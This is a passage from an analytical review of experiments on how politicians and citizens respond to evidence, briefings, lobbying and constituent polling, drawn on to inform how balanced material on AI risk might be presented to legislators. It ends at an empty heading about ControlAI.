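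The comparison doesn't show that secrecy weakens persuasion. The covert chatbot could argue about the policy only when it came up, so users may have seen only a few arguments. The open conversation also took place after the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument. Suppose only one user in 20 would agree to an openly persuasive conversation, and that these users respond like everyone else. A 21-point effect among them would then average about 1 point across all users (0.05 × 21). Experiments with one-sided texts about AI may overstate the texts' influence for the same reason.

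*DeliberationBench* suggests that talking with a chatbot can affect people's opinions in similar ways to a balanced deliberation. Its chatbot conversations tended to move opinions in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls, including the one on AI. The match doesn't show that either process leads to better opinions.

### What would happen if people chose?

None of these experiments let people choose what to read about AI. The results from Brodeur and colleagues can still be used to work out how much the choice might matter. Suppose everyone has to pick either the positive or the negative text about energy, and each text has the same effect on the people who choose it as it had on the people who received it at random. The average change in support for regulation then depends on how many pick each one:

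| Share who pick the negative text | Average change in support for regulation |
|---|---|
| 20% | −2.3 |
| 50% | +0.6 |
| 80% | +3.5 |

The same two texts could therefore raise or lower support for regulation, depending on which one more people chose to read. Even if equal numbers chose each text and average support stayed the same, letting people choose could make opinion more divided, because readers of the negative text would move 9.7 points away from readers of the positive one.

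People who choose a particular kind of material may not respond to it like everyone else. In the experiment with online workers, mostly negative comments had little effect on people who were already sceptical of algorithms. If sceptics are also the most likely to choose negative material, letting people choose what they read would change opinions less than random assignment suggests. Sceptics would also miss the positive comments, which did change their minds when the researchers assigned those comments to them.

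Predicting the effect of a balanced set is harder still. The simplest estimate is the sum of the two energy texts' effects, 5.4 − 4.2 = +1.2 points. With groups of equal size, this estimate has a standard error of about 5.2 points, so the true sum could plausibly be anywhere from −9 to +11. Adding the effects also assumes that each text has the same effect alongside the other as it does alone. Readers who can compare the texts might instead discount both, or find one far more convincing. One-sided experiments can show that particular material changes opinions, but measuring the effect of competing arguments requires a group that reads both sides.

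## Do politicians weigh evidence as citizens do?

Nearly all participants in the experiments on AI so far were members of the public. Politicians might read the same material differently. They have more practice with complicated information, but they also tend to hold stronger views and have to defend them in public.

The most detailed comparison comes from Denmark. In November 2014, Martin Baekgaard and colleagues at Aarhus University emailed all 2,445 of the country's city councillors, and 954 took part. Two years later, they put the same questions to 1,006 Danish citizens. The study asked about whether public bodies or private companies should provide public services, an issue Danish councils debate and often have to decide. Participants first answered three questions about their views on this, and about a quarter of the councillors gave the answers most favourable to public provision.

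### Reading a table with one right answer

Each councillor then saw a small table about two schools or two road maintenance suppliers and had to say which performed better. Aarhus BSS's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics*, a summary from the university, gives the figures for schools:

| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| One school | 107 | 32 | 77% |
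| Other school | 47 | 9 | 84% |

Councillors had to work out the last column for themselves. The second school did better, but the first looks more successful at a glance because it has more than twice as many satisfied parents. Some councillors read about "school A" and "school B", and others read about a public school and a private one. The researchers decided at random which school had the better figures. They told all the councillors that the figures were fictitious.

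With neutral names, between 73% and 77% of councillors answered correctly, whatever their views on private provision. Accuracy depended heavily on those views when the labels were "public" and "private". Among councillors with the strongest views, an estimated 84% to 98% answered correctly when the figures favoured the side they preferred, but only 38% to 61% did when the figures favoured the other side. For example, when the private school did better, 97% of the strongest supporters of private provision said so, compared with 56% of the strongest supporters of public provision.

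The labels therefore made some councillors more accurate and others less accurate. One possible reason is that people stop checking once they see an answer they like. A supporter of public schools who sees 107 satisfied parents next to the words "public school" may not calculate the percentages, while a supporter of private schools has a reason to do so.

The labels had a statistically significant effect in three of the four comparisons, and the effect in the fourth was in the same direction (p = 0.12). Citizens showed a similar bias about schools but no clear bias about roads. The differences between citizens and politicians were not statistically significant.

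Sticking to one's view in this test can be reasonable. If the parents were a sample, the 7-point gap between the schools would have a standard error of about 6 points, so it would be weak evidence about which school was better. A councillor with good reason to think that public schools usually do better could sensibly remain unconvinced. Baekgaard and colleagues accept that this might explain some of the result, but they think bias is more likely because they asked respondents to judge the figures alone.

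They also tested whether more evidence would help. All the councillors compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after injuries, using one, three or five sets of figures, each for a different kind of injury. Each set favoured the same provider by a similar margin, with success rates of about 83% and 75%. A councillor who doubted the first set should have found five sets more convincing.

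Instead, councillors' attitudes seemed to matter more when they were given more figures. When the private provider did better, the gap in accuracy between its strongest supporters and strongest opponents was 28 percentage points with one set of figures and 50 points with five. Most of the increase came from councillors who liked the correct answer, whose accuracy rose from 77% to 92%. Accuracy among those who disliked it changed little.

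The evidence that extra figures widen the gap is fairly weak. The increase was statistically significant only with five sets of figures, and only when the private provider did better. Citizens showed no such pattern. Good Authority's *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, the researchers' own article for a general audience, goes further, stating that more information reinforced politicians' prior attitudes. But the researchers measured those attitudes only before the councillors saw any figures, so they couldn't tell whether the attitudes had changed. A safer conclusion is that councillors were no more likely to accept an unwelcome answer after seeing five sets of figures than after seeing one.

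### When politicians have to explain themselves

In Edinburgh, people who expected to justify their opinions did more to connect different perspectives. Christensen and Moynihan tried a similar remedy in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, with 2,109 citizens and 889 Danish councillors, the latter probably in the same 2014 survey. This time the table gave satisfaction figures for two providers of elderly care. Some participants knew in advance that they would have to write a short argument to persuade someone who disagreed about which provider was better.

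The next table shows the estimated results for people with the strongest views. The last column is the share who named their preferred provider when it did better, minus the share who named it when it did worse. A group that always read the figures correctly would score 100, and a group that ignored them would score 0.

| | Right when preferred provider did better | Right when other provider did better | Effect of the figures, in points |
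|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 92% | 57% | 49 |
| Politicians who had to explain | 98% | 44% | 42 |
| Citizens | 83% | 32% | 15 |
| Citizens who had to explain | 81% | 47% | 28 |

Having to explain their answers made politicians more biased. The gap between their accuracy on welcome and unwelcome figures grew from 35 to 54 points, while the same gap among citizens shrank from 51 to 34. The change among citizens could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant.

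Politicians look better in the last column, which Christensen and Moynihan did not calculate. Even those with the strongest views often changed their answer when the figures changed, and did so more often than citizens with equally strong views. Smaller differences in this column, such as the one between 49 and 42, may be due to chance.

Politicians did worse when they had to explain themselves, but not because they made less effort. In a separate experiment, 718 councillors and 1,063 citizens clicked on boxes to reveal figures about two schools. Councillors who had to explain their answer spent 29 seconds looking at the figures, compared with 24 seconds for those who didn't, and may have used the extra time to build a case.

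Christensen and Moynihan suggest that the job itself is responsible. Voters and opponents punish politicians who seem inconsistent, so a politician who has to give reasons may defend the position she already holds. The results don't fit another explanation, that people who enter politics are unusually engaged and opinionated to begin with. If that were the reason, citizens with a strong interest in politics should have reacted like politicians, but their bias fell more than other citizens' did.

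The effect also seemed to depend on experience in office. Having to explain their answers made councillors who had served for at least five years more biased, but had no clear effect on those first elected the year before. When the figures were unwelcome, experienced councillors more often based their arguments on other things, such as fairness or staff training. This fits the idea that politicians learn to argue this way on the job. However, Christensen and Moynihan didn't design the study to test this idea, and the newly elected group was smaller, which made an effect harder to detect.

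The instructions may also have contributed, because participants had to say what they would emphasise to persuade an opponent, which is more like preparing for a debate than answering for one's accuracy. Politicians may respond better when mistakes have consequences. In an earlier experiment, American state legislators who received letters warning that false statements could harm their reputation and election chances were later less likely to get a poor rating from fact-checkers.

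### Civil servants read the figures more accurately

Unelected officials have less reason to defend a party's position. Migchelbrink, Raymaekers and colleagues (2024), in *Public officials' motivated reasoning and their interpretation of policy information*, repeated the Danish test with 438 officials in the government of Flanders, Belgium. When the providers had neutral names, about 11% of the officials chose the wrong one, compared with roughly a quarter of the Danish councillors. When the providers were labelled public or private, 12 of 111 officials chose wrongly if the private provider did better, and 6 of 110 if the public one did.

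Supporters of the public sector may have been slower to recognise a better private provider, but most comparisons showed no bias. There were so few mistakes to analyse that the researchers could easily have missed a modest bias. Telling officials that politicians were very interested in their advice made no detectable difference. Migchelbrink and colleagues also cite earlier research by Lerusse and Van de Walle that found similar bias among local politicians and officials, so working in the civil service may not prevent it.

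### Judging a policy from real research

Politicians seem more open to evidence when they are judging a policy. Daniel Bergan and colleagues, most of them at Michigan State University, tested this with 232 elected local officials in the United States, and described the results in September 2025 in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*

The experiment covered two policies that liberals tend to favour, cash assistance and rent control, and two that conservatives tend to favour, focused deterrence (a strategy for reducing crime) and stand-your-ground laws on self-defence. Each official read real evidence, either strong or weak, on two of the four. Strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, and weak evidence from one small study or an anecdote. On cash assistance, for example, the strong version drew on reviews of American programmes, which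 found that payments were not associated with people working less. The weak version cited a local news story about one small programme in Birmingham, Alabama.

Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence made almost no difference. The article gives no standard errors, but if officials' ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap between the strong and weak versions would have a standard error of roughly 0.4 points for a single policy and 0.2 for all four combined. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the overall result.

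Ideology affected how officials rated the evidence on two policies. Conservatives were more likely than others to find weak evidence on rent control convincing, but this difference disappeared when the evidence was strong. On cash assistance, conservatives were less convinced than others even by strong evidence.

Other research supports the finding that politicians respond to evidence. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, gave American state and local policymakers established expert findings on three policy debates. Their beliefs and policy preferences moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran the analysis and got almost identical results, which makes a calculation error unlikely but doesn't show that a new group of policymakers would respond the same way.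 Evidence can also change what politicians do. In Brazil, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2019), in *How Research Affects Policy*, found that telling mayors about research on a simple policy made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt it.

Bergan and colleagues did not test a balanced set of evidence. Officials who read strong evidence about rent control became more than a point more supportive of it. Many economists think that rent control reduces the supply of housing, and the officials might have reacted differently if they had also read the best research on that side. The sample may also have been unusually receptive. The researchers recruited the 232 officials from a database of more than 15,000, and people who answer a survey from academics may think more highly of research than their colleagues do.

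### Do politicians notice the quality of evidence?

Two larger studies cast doubt on Bergan and colleagues' interpretation that quality matters. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. The politicians gave somewhat less weight to unreliable evidence, but most still treated it as informative. When a policy appeared to have a large effect, good and bad evidence persuaded them equally.

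Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, found much the same among 1,713 people working in American local government. Most were staff or managers, and only 2.5% were elected. Each participant compared pairs of invented programmes with randomly varied features and said which, if any, they would recommend.

| Change in the description of a programme | Change in the chance of a recommendation, in points |
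|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 |
| Favourable political conditions instead of unfavourable | +8.9 |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | +4.2 |
| Sample of 5,000 people instead of 20 | +3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | +2.2 (could be chance) |

A large effect even made participants think the study behind it was better, although nothing else had changed. Spohn and colleagues suggest that this halo effect may explain why participants paid so little attention to methods.

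The results can be reconciled, because the American messages differed in several ways at once. A review of many studies has a larger sample than a local news story, but it also sounds more authoritative and may describe a clearer benefit. The officials in Bergan's study could have responded to either of those differences without thinking about sample size. Officials don't always favor statistics over stories, however. In survey experiments in Chile, elected officials relied more on accounts of personal experience and consistently ignored statistical information.

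### How can politicians be both biased and persuadable?

The Danish and American researchers measured different things. Baekgaard and colleagues compared politicians with opposite attitudes, while Bergan and colleagues measured how far average support moved. Suppose one official rates a policy at 2 out of 7 and another rates it at 6. Both read strong evidence for it and raise their ratings by a point, to 3 and 7. The evidence has persuaded both of them and raised average support by a point, but they are still four points apart.

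The tasks also put different pressures on politicians. The Danish table had a right answer that was awkward for one side, but its figures were fictitious, so nothing depended on the answer. People often use factual survey questions to express an opinion, especially when a wrong answer has no consequences. By contrast, an American official who moved from 2 to 3 on rent control could take the evidence seriously and still oppose the policy.

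Strong prior attitudes probably also explain part of the difference. Danish parties have long disagreed about private provision of public services, and the councillors had stated their views on it earlier in the survey. Fewer American officials probably had a fixed opinion on something like focused deterrence. Kim found in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* that even unwelcome evidence persuaded partisan citizens, as long as nothing in the experiment stirred up their emotions.

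### Presenting evidence on AI risk to politicians

None of these experiments concerned AI, so their lessons for a balanced file on AI risk are inferences. The Danish results suggest that the file's author should calculate rates for the reader. Suppose a file reports 40 serious incidents among 800 AI systems that had to pass safety tests, and 15 among 150 systems that did not. A legislator who opposes compulsory testing might notice only that the tested systems had more incidents. If the file also gave the rates, 5% and 10%, it would be harder for her to overlook that the untested systems had twice the rate of incidents.

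Giving legislators more evidence probably won't help them accept findings they dislike. Asking them to defend their positions could make them less willing to accept the findings, especially if they have been in office for years. They might weigh the evidence better if they read it privately before having to comment on it in committee. Civil servants could check the tables first, since the Flemish officials made few mistakes with similar ones.

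The American results suggest that a file with four papers on each side could still increase support for the side with stronger research. But if politicians respond mainly to the size of an effect, a weakly supported estimate of a large risk could sway them more than strong evidence of a smaller one. Whoever prepares the file could state the quality of the evidence beside each estimate, though Spohn's participants mostly ignored such information.

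Training might make those statements more useful. *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking* reports that a course for local politicians improved their understanding of statistics and made them willing to pay more for evidence, although political pressures still affected how they used it.

The wording of an estimate matters too. Spohn and colleagues found that participants were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when its effect was described as a percentage change instead of a change in percentage points. If safety tests cut a risk from 2% to 1%, for example, an advocate could write that they halve the risk, and an opponent could write that they reduce it by one percentage point. Both would be right, and a balanced file should give the two original figures.

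A legislator with no settled view on AI may respond to such a file much as the American officials did. If her party later takes a firm position, she may read it more like the Danish councillors did. She may also skip the parts she expects to dislike. *The Politics of Evidence Selection*, which describes a field test with 1,822 candidates in Austria's 2024 parliamentary election, argues that partisanship affects which evidence politicians look at.

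## Do briefings change legislators' positions on bills?

Most experiments with politicians record survey answers, but a few have tested whether information leads legislators to cosponsor a colleague's bill. The most detailed evidence comes from Adam Zelizer's *Legislating while Learning* (2018), which describes experiments in a state legislature in the American South. None of these experiments, or later ones on lobbying and constituents' opinions, concerned AI, but they all used real bills and recorded what legislators did.

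In 2015, Zelizer took an unpaid internship with the legislature's Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group with no formal powers. He chose 16 bills on veterans' affairs, nearly all of that session's, and 76 of the 99 members of the lower house. For each legislator, he picked four of the bills at random and held a briefing on them. This produced 1,216 pairs of a legislator and a bill, 304 with a briefing and 912 without. All 76 legislators agreed to meet him, and he briefed 74 of them in person.

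Zelizer gave each legislator a one-page report on each bill and spent about 15 minutes discussing them. The report named the sponsors and summarised the current law, the problem, the proposed solution and the cost. He told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. One bill, for example, concerned a state scholarship that stopped paying once a student had taken a certain number of courses. Military training courses counted towards the limit, so future officers could lose two semesters of funding. The bill would have exempted those courses, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year.

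Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had been briefed on and 8.1% of the others. The difference of 5.4 percentage points has a standard error of 2.2 points. After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, Zelizer put the effect at 5.0 points, with a 95% range of 1.6 to 8.4. This is strong evidence that the briefings changed public positions, though only about one briefing in 20 produced an extra cosponsor.

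The legislators had few other sources of information on veterans' issues. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans' groups, and the legislature had abolished its veterans committee some years earlier. In the assembly after the committee closed, the typical House member cosponsored 4.7% of veterans bills, down from 12.5%. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), Zelizer said he would expect much smaller effects on prominent, contested issues, where legislators have already thought hard and face pressure from their parties.

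The briefings may also have worked partly by drawing legislators' attention to bills they would otherwise have missed. If that were the whole explanation, the effect should have been smaller for bills that reached the floor, because legislators hear about those anyway. The effect was 5.8 points for those bills and 5.2 for the rest, but the difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so attention could still explain much of the effect.

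### Why the effect was largest among likely supporters

Zelizer estimated how inclined each legislator was to support a bill by counting how many of the sponsor's other bills that legislator had cosponsored. Briefings had little effect on legislators who had rarely cosponsored the sponsor's other bills. Among those who had cosponsored an average number, 10.7% cosponsored the bill after a briefing, compared with 5.1% without one. The difference was larger among legislators who regularly cosponsored the sponsor's bills.

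One explanation is that legislators trust information more when it concerns an ally's bill. The reports displayed the sponsors' names prominently, so legislators could have judged the contents by who sponsored the bill.

The other explanation is that a briefing can raise support equally among legislators but lead only those already close to cosponsoring to sign, even if they all trust it equally. Suppose legislators cosponsor a bill once their support reaches 8 out of 10, and a briefing raises everyone's support by 1 point by making them more certain what the bill would do. A legislator who starts at 7.5 would then sign, while one who starts at 3 would not. Morisi's explanation of the Edinburgh results also relies on information reducing uncertainty.

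If this second explanation is right, the same briefing can push the public positions of likely supporters and opponents further apart even if their private views move together.

The pattern is less certain than the average effect. It was statistically significant when Zelizer measured legislators' leanings by what they cosponsored in the same session, but the briefings could have influenced those choices too. When Zelizer used records from the previous session, which the briefings could not have affected, the pattern was weaker and could be due to chance.

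### A bill with a mistake in it

One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, and Zelizer's briefings were critical of the bill. Of the 21 legislators who received a briefing on it, 13 cosponsored the bill and 16 voted for it. Of the other 55, 43 cosponsored it and 51 voted for it. The share voting for the bill was 16.5 percentage points lower among briefed legislators, with a two-tailed p-value of about 0.06.

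This suggests that briefings can reduce support as well as raise it, and that the legislators weren't just being polite to an intern. But Zelizer chose this bill after the experiment, and it was the only one of the 16 that received any votes against. The sponsor had also corrected the error before asking for cosponsors on the House floor, so some legislators may have withheld support because of a warning that no longer applied.

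### When a colleague has had the briefing

Most legislators in this state share a suite with one or two colleagues, whom they largely choose. Their assistants sit together in a common room, and Zelizer, who had a desk in one of these rooms, noticed that the assistants talked all day. In 2016 he returned to brief legislators on another 16 veterans bills, and this time he never briefed two people in the same suite on the same bill. He then combined the data from both years to see how legislators responded when an officemate had been briefed.

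| Who received the briefing | Effect on cosponsorship, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The legislator only | +4.5 | 1.9 |
| An officemate only | +3.5 | 1.6 |
| Both | +11.8 | 2.9 |

A briefing therefore seems to have influenced an officemate nearly as much as the legislator who was briefed. If Zelizer briefed 20 legislators who each had one officemate, he could expect about 0.9 extra cosponsors among those he briefed and another 0.7 among their officemates. The effect on officemates was 79% of the direct effect in his dissertation, although he put it at about 60% in the 2022 interview. The estimates of both effects are so uncertain that the true ratio could be well under 50% or over 100%.

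The combined effect is 11.8 points, larger than the 8-point sum of the separate effects. If the effects simply added together, chance would produce a combined estimate this large about 5% of the time, so there is some evidence that a briefing and a colleague's example reinforce each other. Zelizer also concluded in the journal version, *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, that colleagues' cues add to other information instead of replacing it.

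The timing of the effects suggests that legislators may look to a colleague when they have to vote. An officemate's briefing had an effect of 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor but only 0.3 points for bills that died in committee, a difference with a two-tailed p-value of about 0.02. In an article for a general audience, Zelizer reported that the direct effects began to appear in about week 8 or 9 of a 14-week session, and the effects on officemates in about weeks 10 to 12. Legislators may have copied a colleague's public position without discussing the contents of the briefing.

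Material can therefore influence a legislator who neither chose nor read it. In this legislature, no one in the study shared a suite with a member of the other party, so the effects of a briefing's omissions could spread within a party without anyone hearing an opposing argument.

### A staff member, an advocate and two lobbyists

Zelizer also used his 2016 briefings to test whether it matters who delivers the information. He assigned some legislators to meet him and others to meet a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who led his own veterans' group and interviewed legislators on public-access television. Both men used the same information. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports this comparison together with three experiments in a wealthier and more professional legislature in the Northeast.

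In the Northeast, a lobbyist for a private college and the president of a trade association for colleges and universities sent legislators information about state funding for higher education. The researchers recorded whether legislators then tweeted their support. They could not use votes or cosponsorship because most of the proposals were single lines in the state budget. The effects in the table are adjusted for differences between bills, with standard errors in brackets.

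| Date | Source and method | Legislators in experiment | Support without the information | Support with it | Adjusted effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Citizen advocate, in person | 81 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| March 2016 | Staff member, in person | 81 | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 (3.1) |
| May 2016 | College lobbyist, by email | 210 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| January 2017 | College lobbyist, by email and post | 206 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
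| March 2018 | Trade association president, by email | 196 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

None of the lobbying raised support. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are wary of information from lobbyists and that a nonpartisan member of staff has more credibility. This is plausible, but the 2016 comparison supports it less than the raw percentages suggest. By chance, two bills that were popular anyway were assigned disproportionately to the staff member, and adjusting for this reduced his apparent effect from about 10 points to 4. The remaining gap between him and the advocate was 5.2 points, with a p-value of about 0.16 if the two estimates are independent.

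Adding the 2015 results strengthens the evidence that the staff briefings had a larger effect than the advocate's. If the staff briefings had the same true effect in both years, the best combined estimate is 4.8 points, 6 points above the advocate's (p about 0.02). But this compares one staff member with one advocate. Zelizer said in the interview that he didn't observe the advocate's meetings and couldn't be sure the advocate had kept to the agreed information. Legislators may have discounted what the advocate said because he wanted the bills to pass, or he may have briefed them less clearly.

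The experiments with professional lobbyists are even harder to compare with the staff briefings, because they used a different legislature, emails instead of meetings, and tweets instead of cosponsorship. In the two experiments with the college lobbyist, legislators in the control group also received an email asking them to tweet their support. These two experiments therefore measured the effect of adding a page of research to a request, not the effect of being lobbied. In the 2018 experiment, the only one whose control group was not contacted, none of the 96 legislators who received the association's email tweeted. That result is compatible with a true effect of up to about 3 percentage points.

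Together, the results still make it unlikely that a sheet of information from any of these lobbyists raised legislators' public support by more than about 3 points. Lobbyists may have more influence when they help draft a bill or persuade a committee chair, which none of the experiments tested. The setting can matter too. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and others in which lobbying legislators' staff raised legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staff member out to dinner.

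### Discussing bills across party lines

Most AI legislation will need votes from people who didn't write it, often including members of another party. Zelizer's third study tested whether discussing a bill could win their support. The 16 members of a bipartisan caucus for first-term legislators put forward 45 of their own bills, and the caucus staff randomly selected one bill per member for discussion at a meeting. Seven members didn't attend, so Zelizer dropped their bills, which left nine selected for discussion and 16 for comparison. He told members which bill to present only after the meeting had begun, so the selection could not have affected who came.

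Without discussion, 9.6% of legislators in the sponsor's party cosponsored a typical bill, compared with 3.9% of those in the other party. Selecting a bill for discussion had no effect on the sponsor's party but raised cosponsorship in the other party by 4.4 percentage points, closing most of the gap. Zelizer suggests that legislators know less about the other party's bills and so have more to learn from hearing about them.

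The finding that briefings reduce party division has not held up well. Zelizer's published article, *Talking Shops* (2022), combined two such experiments from successive years. *Talking* (Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs, 2023) reanalysed the data and reproduced the article's results. The table shows the change in cosponsorship in points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Legislators | Dissertation | Published article |
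|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's party | 0.0 (5.0) | +2.5 (2.1) |
| Other party | +4.4 (2.5) | +1.3 (1.4) |

With more data, the sponsor's own party appeared to move more, but the difference between the parties could easily be due to chance. The overall average effect was 2.0 points (standard error 1.6). Lee-Whiting and colleagues judged the main results robust to other analyses of the same data.

The effect was larger among members of the other party who attended the meetings. They became 5.9 percentage points more likely to cosponsor a bill selected for discussion (standard error 2.9), while those who didn't attend barely changed. This is moderate evidence that legislators can persuade colleagues across party lines if they get them to a meeting, but much weaker evidence that such meetings make a whole legislature less divided.

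The dissertation also found little sign that discussion affected whether bills became law, but its experiment was far too small to tell. Bills selected for discussion were 5 percentage points less likely to pass, with a standard error of 18 points. Votes from the other party rose by an estimated 35 points after adjusting for ideology, but the raw difference was 10 points and only eight bills reached a vote.

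### How much did legislators hear from the other side?

No group in these experiments received balanced material or chose its own. The staff briefings came closest to neutral description. They gave costs as well as benefits and pointed out the error in the flawed bill, but they didn't set out the opponents' best arguments. For example, business groups opposed a 2016 bill that encouraged employers to give veterans paid leave on Veterans Day, and a legislator could learn what such a bill would do without learning why anyone opposed it.

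The college lobbyist used his material to argue for more money. In his sheet on building grants, he explained the programme's legal basis and cost, then argued that funding was too low because only half of the previous year's applications had succeeded. He also credited the programme with helping to create 10,000 jobs. The advocate was supposed to give the same information as the staff member, but he openly wanted the bills to pass.

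In the caucus meetings, the sponsor argued for the bill and colleagues could ask questions. When one member proposed fining drivers who blocked cycle lanes, others asked whether existing laws covered the problem. How much of the opposing case members heard depended on who attended and what they thought to ask.

Such a discussion can miss opposition that emerges later, as happened with a bill outside the experiment. A first-term Democrat told the caucus about a proposal to require booster seats for children up to age 12. A Republican member cosponsored it, and the bill passed the House with the support of two-thirds of members, including most Republicans. Conservative activists then attacked it as costly government interference in parenting. Legislators recalled the bill from the governor's desk. Two-thirds of the House now opposed it, and the Republican withdrew as a cosponsor.

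The activists may have done more to make legislators fear voters than to change their view of booster seats, and one case isn't enough to establish that a fuller discussion would have prevented the reversal. But a legislator who has heard the main objections before she signs is less likely to be surprised by them later. An AI bill would probably meet organised opposition much sooner than a veterans bill, so a position based on one briefing might not last long.

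### Telling legislators what their constituents think

Information about voters' opinions can also change how legislators vote, even when it makes no case for or against a bill. In summer 2008, New Mexico's legislature held a special session on the governor's spending proposals. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents. Zelizer cites an estimate from the study that learning their constituents opposed a tax cut made some legislators up to 50 points more likely to vote against it.

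This evidence is unusually strong because the outcome was a real vote. It also means that one accurate fact can change a legislator's position even if her view of the policy's merits stays the same. A poll showing support for AI regulation might therefore win votes for a bill without legislators learning anything about AI risk.

A much larger project had the opposite result. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 state legislators to use a website showing what their constituents thought about prominent national issues. The first of their two experiments, detailed in Kalla's dissertation, *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (2018), covered eight issues, including abortion, gun purchases and the minimum wage. The researchers sent three rounds of emails and followed up by telephone,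 but only 11% of legislators opened the site. In the second experiment, 2.3% did.

The website offered each legislator data on four of the eight issues, chosen at random. Some legislators saw estimates for their own district, while others saw only figures for their region of the country, which would tell them little about their constituents. Two weeks after the last invitation, a researcher with no apparent connection to the site asked the legislators to estimate local support for all eight policies.

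| Information on the issue | Average error in estimating constituents' support, in points |
|---|---|
| District figures | 17.5 |
| Regional figures only | 15.8 |
| None | 17.9 |

The district figures made no detectable difference to legislators' accuracy, their own opinions or how they said they would vote. However, only 22% of those who had opened the site, fewer than 60 people, answered the survey, and the results don't rule out a reduction in the average error of up to 6 points, or about a third. Even a reduction that large among the 11% of invited legislators who opened the site would have lowered the average error across all those invited by only 0.7 points.

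Kalla and Porter suggest that elected officials may resist factual information. The number of legislators who never opened the site shows low interest, but resistance is harder to establish from so few answers. In the survey, two-thirds of legislators said that polling information would make them more likely to follow their constituents' views than to try to change them. They may have been sincere but lacked the time to log in.

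The two projects differed in ways that could explain their results. The New Mexico legislators received figures on an unfamiliar, one-off proposal shortly before voting on it. The website covered long-running disputes on which most legislators already had a public position, and they had no particular vote to prepare for. About 80% of the answers in the control group already matched the majority view in the district, which left less room for improvement.

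How the information is delivered probably matters too. Zelizer briefed nearly everyone he approached, in their own offices, while Kalla and Porter relied on legislators to visit a website. If a research service posts a balanced file on AI online, it may find that few legislators open it. Many more would probably hear what was in it if a staff member briefed them in their offices in the weeks before a vote.

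## What has been tried with legislators on AI?

None of the randomised briefings on real bills concerned AI. In the closest experiment on AI, Schiff and Schiff, two researchers at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. The emails invited the legislators to a webinar on AI that December.

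The researchers randomly varied the email's content. Some legislators received a narrative, such as the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others received factual information with a fact sheet. The control group received only a short description of the think tank and a link to its website. The researchers also varied whether the email emphasised economic and geopolitical competition or AI's social and ethical effects.

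An office counted as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control group, engagement was 34% higher for narratives and 28% higher for expert information. Emails about ethics drew as much engagement as emails about competition, whatever the legislator's party.

Schiff and Schiff's London School of Economics article on the experiment gives only relative increases. The absolute increases depend on what share of control offices engaged, as the table shows for three hypothetical rates.

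| Engaged in control group | Engaged after expert information | Engaged after narrative | Extra offices per 1,000 from narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3 |
| 5% | 6.4% | 6.7% | 17 |
| 20% | 25.6% | 26.8% | 68 |

If each of the three types of email went to about 2,430 offices, a 28% increase could easily be due to chance unless at least about 4% of the control group engaged. At all three rates in the table, the difference between narratives and expert information is too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the increase over the control group may also have come from what the emails linked to, since a story or fact sheet is more tempting to click on than a think tank's home page.

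### Why a click is not a position

Schiff and Schiff write in the same article that narratives were at least as "persuasive" as expert information, but their study measured only engagement. The emails didn't ask anyone to support a bill, and opponents of regulation also had reasons to attend the webinar.

The overall effect would have been small even if everyone who clicked had changed their mind in the same direction. Suppose 5% of the control group engaged, which would mean that narratives led 17 more offices per 1,000 to engage. If the linked story raised each of those legislators' support by 10 points on a 100-point scale, average support across the 1,000 would rise by 0.17 points.

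Research on other subjects shows that a message can attract legislators' attention without leading them to act, and can even lose their support. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails—but only Democrats* (2022) describes an experiment with emails about adverse childhood experiences. Adding economic data to state figures increased the rate at which legislators viewed the first email by 42.6%, but local and economic data had no effect on how many clicked on the policy brief or asked for a consultation. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that narratives could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies.

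The emails are more informative about who seeks information on AI. Legislators engaged much more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, although they probably already had better access to expertise. Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI also engaged more. These characteristics were not randomly assigned, so other differences between states may explain the pattern. But it suggests that a voluntary webinar may be least effective for legislatures with fewer staff and shorter sessions, which have the greatest need for one.

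### What ControlAI told British parliamentarians

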